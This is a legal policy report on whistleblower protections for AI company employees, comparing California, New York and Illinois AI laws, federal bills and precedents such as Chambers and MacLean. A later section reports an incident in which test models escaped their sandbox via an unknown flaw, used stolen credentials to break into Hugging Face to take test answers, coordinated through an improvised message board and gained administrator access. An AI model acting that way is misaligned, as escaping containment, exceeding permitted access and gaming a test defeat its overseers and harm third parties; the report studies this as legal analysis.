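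The rewrite also removed a duty that would have helped employees. The version signed in December barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." An employee who thought a model was too dangerous to release could have reported a violation of that rule, much as an aviation worker can cite the FAA's ban on careless or reckless operation. The new text requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan but does not forbid them to release a dangerous model.

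New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, still protects AI employees in the state. The version on the New York State Senate website protects an employee who tells a supervisor or public body about a practice that she reasonably believes breaks the law, or that poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." The older text, in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, covered a danger only if it resulted from a violation of law. Catherine Coward, the Georgia nurse who complained about understaffing, would have had a better case under the current New York law than in Georgia.

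Section 740 is broader than SB 53. It protects employees whatever their duties, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that it also protects contractors and covers significant harm to even one person. Under section 740, the employee in Bullock and Arnold's example could report a model that helps people plan cyberattacks without having to show that it acts on its own or could harm more than 50 people. Section 740 also covers reports of RAISE Act violations, because they are violations of law.

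New York law generally requires an employee to try to notify her employer before she goes to a public body. The State Assembly's *A. 7743*, a bill that would delete this rule, lists the exceptions. For example, an employee can go straight to the government if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy the evidence. AIR21 lets a worker go to the government first in every case.

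### Illinois's AI law and Whistleblower Act

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). Section 20 of the act closely follows California's whistleblower provisions (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 0538*). It protects reports of danger from a catastrophic risk or of a breach of the act and, like California's law, bans restrictive contracts. The May 2026 draft defined covered employees in almost the same words as California's SB 53 (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026).

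California's SB 53 already requires the same anonymous internal channel as the Illinois act, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the channel as an improvement on California. Illinois's more useful addition is letting employees report to the state emergency management agency, which administers the act. Unlike its California counterpart, the agency can receive warnings of danger as well as reports of violations.

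Section 20 lacks California's provisions on burdens of proof, injunctions and attorney's fees. The act also creates no private right of action, so private parties cannot sue a developer for breaking it. An employee fired for giving a warning would therefore probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

The general act is broader. It forbids retaliation against any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's practice breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. It protects her whether she reports the practice to a government agency, a supervisor, an officer or a board member, or only threatens to. The danger does not have to come from a catastrophic risk, so an Illinois engineer worried about a model that helps human hackers would be better protected by this law than by the AI law.

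The AI act also added a paragraph to the Whistleblower Act that protects employees who disclose a violation of the AI act "in good faith." This paragraph doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, although the general paragraphs next to it do. An employee who gave a newspaper evidence that her company had broken the act might argue that it protects her. The company would answer that legislators would have mentioned the press if they had meant to protect disclosures to it. The paragraph also refers to a "violation," not a suspected one, so it may not protect an employee who turns out to be wrong. Reporting to a supervisor or government agency would be safer, since the general paragraphs protect a good faith belief.

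The table sets out the protections in the three states.

| | Who is protected | Danger with no broken rule | Broken rules | Recipients in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, from a catastrophic risk | SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities |
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | No | Any law | Any government agency |
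| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody | No | None | None |
| New York, section 740 | Employees and contractors | Yes | Any law | Public bodies, usually after telling the employer |
| Illinois, AI act | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, from a catastrophic risk | The AI act | Emergency management agency, Attorney General, federal authorities |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | All employees | Yes | Any law | Any government agency |

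Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three frontier laws to work as a national standard, because developers offer the same models in every state. But an employee's protection depends on which state's employment law applies to her. A researcher in San Francisco and one in New York who report the same problem could have different rights.

### When a company's promise becomes law

The state AI laws make some of a developer's own commitments binding, whereas Boeing could break its own design requirements for MCAS without necessarily violating FAA standards. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. A developer that ignores its framework breaks state law, and an employee can report the violation. The New York and Illinois laws impose the same duty, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In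 Illinois the duty begins in 2028, a year after the whistleblower protections, so employees there will have fewer violations to report in 2027.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that, before each new model is released, outside experts will check whether it could help with biological weapons. No statute requires that check, but if the company releases a model without it, an employee can report a violation without having to show that the model is dangerous. In California, section 1102.5 would protect her even if she were not a covered employee.

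But the company writes the promise, and no agency has to approve it the way the FAA approves an airline's manual. According to the California Legislature analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of its weights and the risks of using it inside the company. A developer that left out a topic would break the law, but one that covered them all might comply even if it set its danger threshold so high that no model ever reached it.

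Vague wording causes a similar problem. A promise to "consider appropriate testing" is harder to break than a promise to test every model, so it gives employees less to report. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while the May 2026 version of the Illinois bill required only a description of how it "approaches" them. Employees may therefore find New York frameworks easier to cite.

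A developer can also change its framework, and New York gives it 30 days to publish a major change and the reasons for it. It could drop the promise about outside experts, release a model the next day and tell the public weeks later. An employee who reported the release in the meantime would be wrong about the violation, but the reasonable belief standard should protect her because she relied on the published version. Once she knew of the change, she could no longer call the missing check a violation and would have to qualify for protection under a danger-based test.

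Anthropic argued in its letter that SB 53 would stop competition from pushing companies to weaken their safety programs, because they would be publicly accountable for their commitments. The law could also encourage companies to promise less, because employees can report broken commitments and the state can seek penalties for them. Publication at least lets outsiders see when a company does this. From 2028, Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers' compliance, which could support or contradict an employee's account.

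Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban applies regardless of what a company chooses to promise. An employee who knows that her company has misdescribed an alarming test result can report that as a violation, but only to the government or inside the company.

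### What federal preemption would displace

Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption, and has considered doing so for state AI laws several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). That December President Trump signed an executive order that raised the possibility of lawsuits against states over "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). A White House policy framework of March 2026 calls for a federal standard to replace state AI rules (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus*, 2026). An executive order or a policy framework cannot repeal a state law, so these steps leave SB 53 in force unless Congress or a court acts.

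The Great American AI Act draft poses the clearest threat to the state laws. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. States could still enforce laws of general application and laws on what happens after a model's release. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the clause to affect the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws most. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes this effect as turning the three laws into national standards and says general labor and workplace protections would be preserved.

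The general whistleblower laws should therefore survive, including the danger-based tests in New York and Illinois. SB 53's whistleblower section is harder to classify. It is part of the Labor Code and regulates how an employer treats its staff, so an employee could argue that it does not regulate model development. But it applies only to frontier developers, and Trahan's office lists whistleblower rules among those the draft would make national, so a company would probably argue that Congress meant to replace it.

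If the clause did displace SB 53, employees would lose their right to notice and to an anonymous channel, neither of which the draft requires. The state framework duty would also be displaced, but the draft has its own. Because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, a California employee could still report a company for violating its framework. The state laws could return after three years, at about the time the draft's own framework and audit duties expired.

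Other federal proposals would leave the state laws in force. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three frontier bills from late 2026 would override stronger state laws. Gitau and colleagues assume that the state laws would remain in force beside the AI Whistleblower Protection Act when they criticize how it treats reports about state AI law.

The states have also allowed for federal rules. Illinois will treat a developer that follows a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document as complying with the state act to that extent. The federal document must require incident reports and independent audits, but it does not have to protect whistleblowers. A developer could claim that following it excuses the company from section 20, though this is a weak argument if the document has no rule on retaliation. A developer that chooses this route but fails to meet the federal standard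 violates the Illinois act, even if the standard is only guidance. An employee could then report the failure as a breach of state law.

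## Can a test of danger replace a test of rule-breaking?

Congress already protects government employees, railroad workers and employees of car manufacturers who report dangers even when no rule has been broken. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act takes its key phrase from the law for government employees. All three existing laws also protect workers who report rule-breaking, and there are good reasons to do the same for AI.

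### Where rules are many and where they are few

Whistleblower wording that protects many reports in aviation can protect very few in AI, which has far fewer safety rules. If Congress copied AIR21's list of protected reports into an AI law and changed only the names of the industry and the regulator, the law would not cover most of the warnings that researchers have said they want to give.

Sayidali and colleagues give the recent example of an OpenAI model that, during cybersecurity tests, broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this could have described a serious danger but would have struggled to name a federal rule that OpenAI was breaking. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected her if she had warned the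 government.

Rules also tend to follow accidents. Congress made manufacturers disclose systems like MCAS only after the 737 MAX crashes. A rule-based test gives the weakest protection to a worker who notices a danger before anyone has regulated it, although her warning may be the most useful. The law firm Fisher Phillips reported in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) that more than twenty public interest groups made a similar point in a June 2025 letter urging the Senate to pass the AI bill.

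A danger-based test would also have gaps. If Congress replaced AIR21's test with one based on danger, the mechanic who reported a skipped step in a landing gear inspection would have to argue that the omission created a serious risk, and often it would not have. An AI employee who learned that her company had filed a late incident report would have the same difficulty. Small breaches like these are worth reporting because regulators rely on accurate records to find large ones.

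A rule can protect an employee who warns of a danger that a court would otherwise consider too unlikely. The FAA requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to be extremely improbable, so an engineer who reports one that is only improbable is alleging a violation. Under the danger-based test for government employees, the low probability would count against him.

### What a rule-based test offers employers

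Under a rule-based test, an employer can find out in advance which reports it may not punish, because the regulations are public. No published list defines what counts as a danger. Fisher Phillips, which advises employers, warned that under the AI bill companies could face complaints about "allegedly biased algorithms, safeguards deemed insufficient, or other subjective concerns." Industry groups in California objected to SB 53 on similar grounds.

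Insufficient safeguards are a better example than biased algorithms of a danger that a rule-based test could miss, because a biased hiring tool may well break discrimination law. Two competent researchers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe to release. If the company fires one of them, a judge at the Labor Department may have to hear expert evidence on a question the field has not settled.

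The reasonable belief standard makes the judge's task easier, because the judge only has to decide whether a similar researcher could have shared the employee's view. But leading scientists disagree widely about the risks of AI, so many views will count as reasonable and the standard may exclude few complaints. Employers would have to assume that almost any serious warning from a qualified employee was protected.

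Under a danger-based test, an employer could still release the model and could still dismiss the employee for poor work. It would lose only the power to punish her for the warning. Its main cost would be defending claims by employees it had dismissed for other reasons who had also, at some point, raised a concern. A danger-based test makes such claims easier to bring, and AIR21's burden of proof, which the AI bill would adopt, makes them expensive to defeat.

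Employers also worry that reports will reveal secrets. A mechanic can usually describe a missed inspection without giving away anything valuable, but a researcher who wants to explain why a model is dangerous may have to describe how it works, what it can do and how to get around its safeguards. These details could help a competitor or an attacker. The AI bill reduces this risk by limiting who may receive a report and by protecting only a "lawful act" of providing information. The law for government employees, by contrast, protects disclosures to anyone, including journalists.

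### "Substantial and specific danger" and the Chambers case

The phrase "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" dates from the civil service reforms of 1978, although the law now usually cited for it is the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989.

A 1978 Senate report gave two examples to show which complaints should be protected. An Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained that the agency was not doing enough for the environment would not be protected, but a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who said that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would be. The engineer identifies something specific that could fail, while the EPA employee offers only a general opinion.

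Teresa Chambers's case fell between those examples. She was chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols federal parks, parkways and monuments around Washington. In 2003 the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for the force. Chambers told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staff member that a shortage of officers put the public at risk. The Interior Department placed her on leave within days of the *Post* article and dismissed her in July 2004.

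She appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears cases from federal employees. The Board treated her case as a policy disagreement, which it held could qualify for protection only if no reasonable person could defend the policy, and reasonable people could defend a budget. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit rejected that reasoning because the Board had taken its standard from cases on gross mismanagement, a separate category in the statute. An employee who criticizes a policy may also be disclosing a danger that the policy causes, and the Board had to consider the danger separately.

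The court then set out the factors that help to show whether a danger is substantial and specific:

- How likely is the harm? A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify.
- When might it happen? Harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- How bad would it be?

The likelihood and timing of a harm bear on whether the danger is specific, and its severity bears on whether the danger is substantial. The court did not say that great severity could make up for low likelihood. This matters for AI because researchers often warn of outcomes they consider improbable but disastrous. A one percent chance of thousands of deaths is a serious risk by most standards, but a court following *Chambers* might still call it speculative.

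When the case came back, the Federal Circuit decided in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) that at least one of Chambers's statements qualified. She had told the reporter that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The harm had already happened, she had identified its cause, and her experience in public safety made it reasonable to believe the two were connected. The court refused to protect her statement that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, because a budget figure alone does not reveal a danger. It sent the case back for the Board to reconsider her dismissal.

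Traffic accidents on one road are far less serious than the catastrophic risks that SB 53 requires, which supports Sayidali and colleagues' point that courts have not reserved this test for disasters. But the decision also favors dangers that are already evident. The Federal Circuit observed that employees in past cases had succeeded with evidence of actual harm, such as a worker coughing up blood after the Air Force's sandblasting, or of "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm."

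Two of the cases it listed involved forecasts and are more encouraging for AI researchers. In one, an employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a plan to make people without the right training responsible for safety. Her detailed account of the risks was enough to get her a hearing. In the other, a designer of body armor for the Army warned that real mines were far more powerful than the ones he had been told to design against, so soldiers who relied on the armor could be killed or maimed. His complaint was that the specification was wrong, even if the armor met it, much like a complaint that a compliant aircraft is unsafe.

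Employers can find support in *Chambers* too. The two Board members who reconsidered her case read the same newspaper article, but one thought that several of her statements disclosed a danger and the other thought that none did. The court ruled in her favor almost six years after her dismissal. If specialists in this law could not agree on what the test covered, a manager at an AI company would have trouble predicting that.

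### Robert MacLean and the canceled missions

The best-known use of the Whistleblower Protection Act in aviation concerned security. Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), an armed officer who flies on passenger aircraft to stop hijackings. Because he was a government employee, he came under that act and not AIR21. The Supreme Court described what happened in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015).

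In late July 2003 the Department of Homeland Security warned that al Qaeda was planning suicide hijackings, and that at least one attack could come by the end of the summer. The TSA briefed every air marshal in person. A few days later it sent MacLean a text message canceling all overnight missions from Las Vegas, where he was stationed, until early August. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and an agent in the department's Inspector General's office told him nothing could be done.

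MacLean then told an MSNBC reporter. After the story appeared, several members of Congress criticized the cancellations, and within 24 hours the TSA put the marshals back on the flights. The agency did not know who had talked until 2004, when MacLean criticized the marshals' dress code on television in disguise and colleagues recognized his voice. During the investigation he admitted disclosing the text message. The TSA fired him in April 2006 for revealing sensitive security information.

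MacLean had a strong claim on the *Chambers* factors. The government had described the method and likely period of an attack, and the possible harm was an attack like September 11. Any one flight from Las Vegas was unlikely to be attacked, but the danger was hardly speculative, because the TSA had just briefed all its air marshals about it.

MacLean's case would also have passed a rule-based test. Federal law required marshals on flights that presented high security risks and gave priority to nonstop, long-distance flights, so he believed the cancellations were illegal as well as dangerous. AIR21 would have protected an airline employee with the same belief if she told her employer or the FAA, but probably not if she went to MSNBC. The wording that mattered most in MacLean's case was "any disclosure," which let him talk to a reporter.

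The statute does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" or information that an executive order requires employees to keep secret for defense or foreign policy reasons. TSA regulations prohibited MacLean's disclosure, but the Supreme Court ruled for him by seven votes to two in January 2015. It held that regulations did not count as "law" in this exception, because Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same sentence. Chief Justice John Roberts added that an agency could otherwise escape the whistleblower statute by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. The Court also found that the statute behind the TSA's rules did not prohibit the disclosure, since it only told the agency to write regulations.

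The Court did not decide whether the canceled missions were a substantial and specific danger. The Justice Department focused on the danger of the disclosure, stressing in its *Reply Brief for Petitioner* that publicly naming flights without marshals had "compromised flight safety." It also warned that protecting MacLean would let each of the TSA's 60,000 employees judge whether security information should stay secret, when most of them would not know why the agency had made a decision. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented with Justice Anthony Kennedy, shared that concern. Roberts called it legitimate but said that Congress or the President would have to address it, for example by exempting the TSA from the law, as Congress had exempted the FBI and the CIA.

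The government's argument also applies to AI. An engineer who tells the public that a company guards its model weights badly also tells thieves where to look. A warning that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent may lead people to ask it. Much of this risk comes from publication, which the AI bill does not protect. A similar rule would have protected MacLean for speaking to his supervisor, and probably to the Inspector General, but not to MSNBC. If he had spoken only to the first two, he would not have told hijackers about the flights, but the flights might have gone without marshals, because neither official did anything.

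His victory took a long time and did not secure his job. In November 2015 a judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the department to cancel his dismissal and give him back pay with interest (Government Executive, *Air Marshal Whistleblower Wins Job Restoration With Back Pay*, 2015). The TSA fired him again in March 2019, which he called further retaliation (Government Executive, *TSA Air Marshal Whistleblower Fired for Second Time*, 2019).

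### Hazards on railroads and defects in cars

Congress has applied a danger-based test to private railroads since 2007, using a complaint procedure borrowed from AIR21. This precedent weakens an objection employers might raise, that a test written for government agencies does not suit private companies. The text, in OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, first bars railroads from punishing workers for reporting conduct they reasonably believe violates a federal law, rule or regulation on railroad safety. Subsection (b) separately protects "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition," so the worker does not have to allege a violation. The mechanic who complained about an exhausting but legal night schedule would probably have had a claim if she had repaired locomotives instead of aircraft.

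Two appeals courts have read this protection generously, as the Congressional Research Service's *Courts Clarify Federal Railroad Safety Act Employee Protection* (2022) explains. Cody Ziparo, a conductor for the railroad CSX, complained that his supervisors were pressing workers to falsify tracking data to improve their performance figures. He considered this unsafe because the pressure left employees stressed and distracted. CSX later dismissed him over a damaged track switch. A trial judge threw out his claim, ruling that a reasonable person would not have considered this a hazard and that a hazard had to be a physical condition. In 2021 the Second Circuit rejected both points and held that "good faith" requires only an honest belief.

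The Eighth Circuit reached the same view that year in the case of Daniel Monohon, a track inspector for the railroad BNSF. He had objected to wearing a seat belt in a truck that runs on rails because it might stop him from jumping out if a train came, and BNSF dismissed him. A jury found for Monohon, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, finding his concern unreasonable. The appeals court held that the concern did not have to be reasonable.

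An honest belief test largely removes the dispute over scientific judgment. The court doesn't need an expert to say whether seat belts make inspectors safer. It only has to decide whether Monohon meant what he said, although an absurd claim may suggest that he did not. The drawback is that a railroad must tolerate objections to its own safety rules from workers who are plainly wrong. At an AI company, such a test would cover every sincere fear an employee had about a model, so Congress chose a more cautious standard in the AI bill by requiring a reasonable belief.

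Railroad workers face a stricter test when they refuse to work because of a hazard than when they report one. The refusal is protected only if a reasonable person would conclude that the hazard poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury and that there is no time to remove it another way. The worker must also warn the railroad if possible. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can require more evidence when a worker's action costs the employer more. An AI law could likewise set an easier test for an engineer who writes a memo than for one who refuses to launch a model.

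The law protecting whistleblowers in the car industry falls between the two kinds of test. Section 30171 of title 49 protects employees of manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships who provide information about "any motor vehicle defect, noncompliance, or any violation" of certain reporting duties, in the words of OSHA's *Moving Ahead for Progress in the 21st Century Act (MAP-21)*. OSHA notes elsewhere that the government can order a recall if a vehicle fails to meet a federal standard or has a safety-related defect, so a car may meet every standard and still have a defect that its maker must fix.

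OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid* (2020) describes an engineer at a parts company who reasonably believes that a fault in a steering column can set off the driver's airbag. The company decides not to report the fault because a recall would be expensive, and he tells the government. He is protected because he reported a defect, and he would be protected even if his belief turned out to be wrong. His report has to be specific enough to investigate, but he does not have to name a legal provision.

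This wording would have helped an engineer who had worried about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. It would have helped Ed Pierson less, because he was complaining about exhausted workers, not a faulty part. "Defect" would also suit AI badly. A model that helps a user design a pathogen may be working exactly as its developer built it, and a company could say that a general ability to answer chemistry questions is not a fault. "Danger" avoids that argument, which may be a reason to prefer it for AI.

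The table compares these laws with the AI bill.

| | Government employees | Railroads | Car manufacturers | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger covered | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A hazardous safety or security condition | A motor vehicle defect | A failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
| Belief required | Reasonable | Honest, according to two appeals courts | Reasonable | Reasonable |
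| Who may receive the report | Anyone, unless a statute or executive order forbids it | Not specified | The employer or the Secretary of Transportation | Officials, Congress, supervisors and others at the company who can act |
| Rule-breaking also covered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Workers in the other three groups can report a danger without saying how their employer has dealt with it. The AI bill, however, protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues, writing for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and another advocacy group, call this phrase unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it.

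They make three criticisms. First, an employee would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. Second, the bill does not define an "appropriate" response, and courts could take years to work out what it means. Third, a company could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had nothing to report, so she would have to win the same argument that got her fired in order to be protected.

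The bill's reasonable belief standard partly addresses this problem because it applies to the company's response as well as to the danger. A superficial response would rarely defeat an employee's claim, because most researchers would recognize it as superficial.

There is also a reasonable argument for the existing phrase, which protects only reports that accuse the company of handling a danger badly. AI developers employ testers to attack their models and record every harmful thing the models can do. If the bill protected every report of a danger, much of this routine work would be protected whistleblowing, and a company that later dismissed a tester for poor performance might face a claim based on any of dozens of reports. The phrase also suits the words "conduct" and "misconduct" in section 3 of the bill before the U.S. Congress, since a model's ability to design a pathogen is a danger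 but not something anyone has done.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because an employee with a protected report would still have to show that the report contributed to her dismissal. Companies rarely fire anyone for a routine test result that they asked for and welcomed. The reports that lead to trouble are the ones managers did not want to hear, and the law should cover those.

*Chambers* suggests a better reason for removing the phrase "failure to appropriately respond." In that case, the Merit Systems Protection Board wrongly treated a question about danger as a question about whether management's decision was defensible, and a federal appeals court had to correct it. The phrase would put management's decision back into the test. A company that had studied a risk carefully and released the model anyway could argue, as the Interior Department did about its budget, that reasonable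 people might have made the same choice. That should not be enough to defeat a claim under the reasonable belief standard, but lawyers would certainly try it. Boeing's managers, who rejected Curtis Ewbank's proposal three times, would have had a similar defense.

Congress could keep the useful part of the phrase by protecting reports of a substantial and specific danger *or* of a failure to respond to one. The first half would cover the researcher who lost her job the day after finding that a model could help design a pathogen. Section 3 would need a small change to cover dangers as well as conduct. The case law on government employees, which limits protection for vague and distant fears, would then apply directly and give companies some notice of what the law protects, which a new phrase can't do.

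### Protecting the warning or imposing a duty

Congress could also leave the rule-based test as it is and give employees a broader rule to cite. Pilots already benefit from this approach, since the FAA makes them responsible for the safety of each flight. A law might forbid developers to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of serious harm, as New York's did until legislators rewrote it. Existing whistleblower laws that cover any violation of law would then protect an employee who reported such a release.

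A duty like that would do more than a danger-based test, because it would apply to the company's product as well as to its treatment of employees. A whistleblower law only stops a company from punishing the person who warns it, so the company may still release the model she warned about.

A broad duty would be harder to pass and harder to apply. A developer that misjudged an uncertain risk could face penalties, or a ban on its product, under a standard as vague as the one employers dislike in whistleblower law. The objection about notice is therefore stronger against a broad duty than against a danger-based test, under which a cautious company can avoid liability by not retaliating. A broad duty would also need a regulator with the staff to judge models, whereas a danger-based test could use an existing Labor Department procedure from the day it became law.

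MacLean's experience suggests that a duty may do little without enforcement. He believed federal law already required marshals on the flights, but the Inspector General's office told him nothing could be done. The TSA changed its mind because of the press and members of Congress.

The law for car manufacturers comes closest to combining the two approaches. The engineer who reports the airbag fault does not need to identify a broken standard, and the company must notify the government and owners once it decides that a defect affects safety. The government can then order a recall. If Congress passed both the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the FRONTIER Act, an AI employee could similarly report a danger, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But if she reported a smaller danger that was still substantial and specific, she would keep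 her job, and no official could act against the model unless it broke some other rule.

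## Which AI safety warnings would each law cover?

This section compares how the laws would treat five warnings, two from reported events at OpenAI and three hypothetical. The "AIR21-style test" is AIR21's list of protected reports with AI safety in place of aviation safety, under the federal rules in force in December 2026. The answers for section 113 assume that Congress has passed the whole Great American AI Act draft, including its duty to follow a published framework. All the workers are in California.

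### An engineer who foresaw the Hugging Face breach

According to OpenAI (2026), in July 2026 it was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could carry out cyberattacks, and had made both less likely to refuse harmful requests. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal program, Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, used it to get online, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers. They then used stolen credentials and other flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers and take the answers.

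Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

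California sued OpenAI in November 2026. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI calls the breach unprecedented and says its models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

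Suppose an infrastructure engineer outside the safety team saw the June 27 alert, told her manager the test should stop, and lost her job.

An AIR21-style test would probably not protect her, since no federal AI safety rule required OpenAI to stop. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote in a September letter to OpenAI that some of what the company had disclosed "could be considered a federal crime." But the federal law against breaking into computers is not an AI safety rule, and in June she was predicting a break-in, not reporting one. Douglas, the pilot, won with a forecast because FAA rules made him responsible for judging whether the flight would be safe, and she had no similar rule to rely on.

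The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably protect her. It covers dangers from developing AI as well as from selling it, so it does not matter that OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. The deciding question is whether OpenAI responded "appropriately" to the alert. OpenAI could say that its staff investigated and made a sensible decision given what they knew. She would only have to show that an engineer in her position could reasonably have disagreed, and she could point out that the agents had already got around the limits on their network access.

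Other warnings about the same breach would be weaker. A colleague who reported the message board on the day she found it in May would face the same problem as anyone making a first warning under the bill, because OpenAI had not yet had time to respond badly. Axios also reports that one training run had rewarded models for exploiting their environment. If a researcher had noticed this and warned only that it would one day lead to an escape, OpenAI could have called the danger speculative under the *Chambers* factors.

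The bill's category for security vulnerabilities might cover a different kind of report, such as a complaint about an unpatched flaw. On July 19, OpenAI's agents exploited a recently disclosed flaw in a Linux machine underneath the test environment and eventually gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. A human thief could have used the same flaw. An engineer who had complained that it was unpatched would not have needed to show any danger to the public, as long as the flaw could have let someone steal the models.

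Section 113 has no security category, but the engineer from June could describe the escape as a substantial and specific danger without having to criticize OpenAI's response to the alert. She would be protected if the section's reference to the law on government employees works for private workers.

Whether SB 53 covers her depends on her job and the size of the danger. She must have been "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. She was not on the safety team, but handling security alerts might be enough. An agent that attacks other computers without human oversight, or evades its developer's control, fits SB 53's list of catastrophic risks, but she would also need reasonable cause to fear harm above the law's catastrophic threshold.

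The breach seems to have come nowhere near that scale, but the legal test is what she could reasonably have feared in June. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term." She could cite them as people with similar knowledge who shared her fear. OpenAI could reply that they were worried about rapid progress toward much more powerful models, not about a message board inside a test. A court could decide this either way.

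California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, would cover an engineer only if she reasonably believed she was reporting a violation of law. Bonta's suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are broad enough to reach careless testing if he is right. These laws might then help AI workers in the way that the FAA's ban on careless or reckless operation helps aviation workers. In June, an engineer would have had trouble showing that she thought poor containment was illegal. Now that the state's attorney general has argued that it is, she could more easily show that her belief was reasonable, even if he loses.

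### The executive dismissed in January 2026

The dismissed executive whom Sayidali and colleagues describe was Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy. She opposed "adult mode," a ChatGPT feature for mature conversations that chief executive Sam Altman had announced in October 2025. OpenAI dismissed her in January. TechSpot, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination and that the dismissal was unrelated to any concerns she raised. She told the *Journal* that the accusation was "absolutely false," according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

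Coverage of her warning would depend partly on what she said about child safety. If she had warned that the feature would produce sexual material depicting children, she would have been warning of a federal crime. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably protect that report, because it covers AI-related breaches of any federal law. Under an AIR21-style test, OpenAI would argue that the criminal law is not a law on AI safety. If she had said only that teenagers would get past the age checks, she would have had no violation of federal AI safety rules to allege.

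She might still have a claim under the danger-based part of the AI bill, where the dispute would be about the words "substantial," "specific" and "public." OpenAI could say that sexual conversations with some underage users are a problem for those families, not a danger to public health. She could answer that ChatGPT has so many users that even a small failure rate would affect many children. A test showing how often minors passed the age check would make her warning much more specific than a general opinion that the feature was unwise. The Federal Circuit drew a similar line when it protected Teresa Chambers's remark about accidents on a parkway but not her remark about the budget.

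OpenAI could also argue that it had not failed to respond, because the feature was still unreleased when it dismissed her. She would say that the failure was going ahead with the launch over her objections. If Section 113 covers reports of danger at all, she would not have to prove a failure to respond under that law, but she would still have to show that the danger was substantial and specific.

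SB 53 would not protect the warning, regardless of her seniority, because sexual content that reaches minors is not one of the kinds of catastrophe the law lists.

Even if a law covered her warning, she would have to prove that the warning contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI has given an unrelated reason for dismissing her.

### A skipped test

In the first hypothetical case, a large developer promises in its published framework to test every new model, before release, for the ability to copy itself to other computers. An engineer who manages releases finds that nobody ran the test on the model released last week. She doesn't know whether the model can copy itself, but she tells her manager about the missed test, and the company fires her.

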